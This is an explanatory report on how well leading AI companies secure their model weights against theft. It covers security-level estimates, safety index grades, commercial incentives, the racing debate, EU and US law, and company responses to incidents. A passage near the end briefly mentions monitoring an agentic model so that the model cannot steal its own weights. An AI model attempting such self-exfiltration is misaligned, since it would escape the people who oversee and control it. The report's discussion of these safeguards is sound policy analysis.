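There are few independent estimates of the companies' actual security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies' published plans before Anthropic rewrote its own, and judged that even if the companies followed them, very powerful models would have only SL3 or SL4 protection, which it called very inadequate. Neither estimate comes from a test in which hackers tried to steal the weights, so a company's real level could be higher or lower.

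The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies but has less information about weights. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. None of the indicators is specifically about protecting weights, so a good grade doesn't show that a company's weights are hard to steal.

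The Index is more useful on whether the companies would stop work if their protection fell short. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some frameworks also lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, it was unclear who could stop a release without top executives' agreement. The reviewers want Anthropic to reverse its change on pausing, whereas Williams and Freund accept the change as more honest.

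Differences in security between AI companies matter because a thief can choose which one to attack. A state that wants a strong model for its own research doesn't need the best one, so it may attack the least protected of the few leading companies.

### Why companies hold back

AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their weights. A leading model is expensive to train, and investors would not want a rival to get it for free. Business customers ask about security before they hand over data. Governments also want secure suppliers, and AI Lab Watch thinks strong security could make a company the US government's preferred supplier.

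However, these reasons push companies to protect against ordinary criminals more than against states. Customers mostly care that their own data is safe. A state that steals a model may use it quietly for research or military work and never compete for customers. Brundage adds that a company with poor security is hard to penalise, because a theft may never become known.

The biggest drawback of protecting model weights from states may be slower research. Researchers on an isolated network have to wait for approvals, can't freely use outside software and can share results with fewer colleagues. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's lead over its competitors in AI is worth $10 billion if nobody steals its model, but $2 billion if a state does. If strong security cut the chance of theft from 60% to 10%, it would save the company $4 billion on average.

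If this security costs $2 billion to build, the company should buy it. But if it also slows research, and the company loses $3 billion of business to faster rivals, the total cost is $5 billion and the company does better without it. Requiring every rival to install the same protection would remove their advantage, bring the cost back to about $2 billion, and make the security worth buying again.

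The company may also be making the wrong choice for everyone else. If a theft would do another $10 billion of harm to outsiders, the security would prevent $9 billion of expected harm in total, nearly twice its cost including lost business. Competition makes the externality problem worse here.

A company could also lose its lead altogether. If it is three months ahead and strict security makes its research 20% slower than a rival's, the rival would catch up in 15 months. That may be less time than the company needs to build the security.

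### The case for putting security first

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that security deserves an even higher priority than preventing AI accidents, partly because safety rules can't work once models have been stolen. A government can't supervise a model if it doesn't know who has a copy, and careful testing by the original developer does little good if a thief has altered the model.

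Companies also have to start on some security measures well before they need them. AI may speed up safety research, because a reasonably safe model can help researchers make the next one safer. But it can do less to speed up security measures that depend on physical things or official procedures, such as new chips, data centres and background checks on staff.

AI Lab Watch similarly concludes that companies should prepare now to switch to SL5 quickly, without necessarily using it yet, because it thinks the move would take at least a couple of years at any reasonable cost. They could start the slow physical work immediately and leave jobs such as finding software flaws until AI can do more of them. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it delayed the prototype of isolated networks and did less on physical security to fix ordinary weaknesses.

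Ordinary security improvements and isolated systems both have merit. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview got in through ordinary weaknesses, and an isolated building does little to protect a company that manages its passwords badly. But ordinary improvements can start at any time, while a company that needs a special chip in 2028 may have to order it now. Anthropic has at least looked at which parts of an isolated system take longest to obtain. Brundage's argument also depends on dangerous models arriving soon. If they were ten years away, companies could probably wait a few years and buy better security more cheaply.

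Brundage does not expect any company to do this alone, because the first one to move could lose ground in the market. He wants companies to improve together, under pressure from governments and the public.

### Is protection against states possible without government help?

RAND's view that SL5 needs government help is plausible, because governments have capabilities that AI companies can't buy. They know more about how foreign hackers work, can investigate staff more thoroughly than a private employer can, and have long experience of running classified networks. Anthropic asked for this kind of cooperation in an early post on security, and suggested treating AI companies like banks and other critical infrastructure.

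Model weights are hardest to protect when the public uses the model. A company could keep a research model in one guarded building, but a popular chatbot has to run in many data centres connected to the internet. A company with only public models could not isolate its weights completely without giving up most of its customers.

This doesn't excuse weak security below SL5, because SL4 would still keep out many attackers. Stopping some thefts helps even if others succeed, because it is probably worse for a dozen groups to have a dangerous model than for one. A company can also make theft difficult enough that a state uses its best hackers on something else.

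The amount of security needed also depends on politics. Anthropic says its SL4 recommendation depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible system of safety rules. The company thinks that if the main AI powers enforced such rules on one another, they would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such system exists, so for now companies have to plan for states trying to steal their weights.

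### Could strong security make the AI race worse?

Strong security might also encourage companies to race, because a lead in AI is worth more if nobody can steal it. In the earlier example, strong security raises the average value of the lead from $5.2 billion to $9.2 billion. A company might respond by spending more to get ahead, and a state that can no longer steal a model might spend more on building one. By this argument, poor security discourages spending on dangerous models because rivals will copy them.

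AI Lab Watch argues, by contrast, that securing model weights gives the leading company time to be careful. If a rival can steal a model immediately, any pause lets the rival overtake the leader with the stolen copy. A company with secure weights and a six-month lead could spend some of those months on safety tests and still be ahead.

Which effect is larger depends on how much the fear of theft holds companies back today, and on what the leader would do with its extra time. The fear seems to have little effect, since companies have kept building larger models even though outside experts think states could probably steal them. Better security would therefore remove only a weak restraint. It is uncertain what the leader would do. Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, but a leader could also use the time to get further ahead.

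Strict security would also slow the company that adopts it, which partly offsets the incentive to race. It would slow safety research too, because safety researchers need to experiment on the newest models. On balance, the racing objection is a reason to combine security with rules about how companies use their lead. Weights still need protection because theft spreads a model to people who have made no safety promises.

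### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the clearest legal duty to protect weights. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

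Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state attackers. The code does not set a RAND level. OpenAI's published framework, which serves as a public summary of its plans under the code, names no class of attacker, although the full version may.

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. Every strong open model therefore reduces the number of closed models the commitment covers.

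California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft. The law doesn't say how good the security must be, and the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a secure data centre. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require developers to publish a framework.

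The EU and California systems differ most in what companies must report after a theft. Companies that follow the EU code have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days. In California, a theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, so a company could have its best model stolen by a foreign state and have no duty under that law to report it. Even the EU reports go to regulators rather than the public, so other AI companies might not get a warning that would lead them to improve their own security.

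US federal policy has focused on the government's own systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. The standards could also help private companies by giving chip makers and builders a reason to develop the necessary parts. The most detailed public standard for protecting weights is still the SL5 Task Force's draft.

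### Have incidents or laws changed spending?

No AI company seems to have published figures showing that an incident or a law led it to spend more on securing model weights. The best evidence is about what companies did.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the strongest example, although OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites Astra's hacking ability as a reason for it. OpenAI put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. It also said it would recommend security controls to outside organisations that run risky tests. That could make theft harder, because thieves often get in through suppliers and contractors. Most of the other measures monitor the model, so they protect more against a model trying to steal its own weights than against a human thief.

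Anthropic moved resources to general security improvements in May 2026, the month after outsiders got access to Mythos Preview. The timing fits the argument that small incidents lead to better security, but the company didn't mention the incident as a reason, and it had planned the improvements anyway.

There is better evidence that Anthropic's own policy changed its security. The company says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and Williams and Freund report that putting ASL-3 into practice took a lot of effort. Anthropic did this before anyone had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model, so a company can improve its security without suffering a loss first. A deadline that affects whether it can release its next product may be enough. But the company sets its own deadline and can remove it, as Anthropic did with the next one before meeting it became expensive.

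Laws have so far had a clearer effect on what companies publish than on what they spend. The Index found that five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. OpenAI (2026) released its governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but the document mainly describes existing practices, so it is not evidence of new spending. Regulators could get better evidence by asking each company for its yearly spending on weight security and the results of attempts by outside experts to steal a decoy model. Companies could report both without revealing enough to help a thief.
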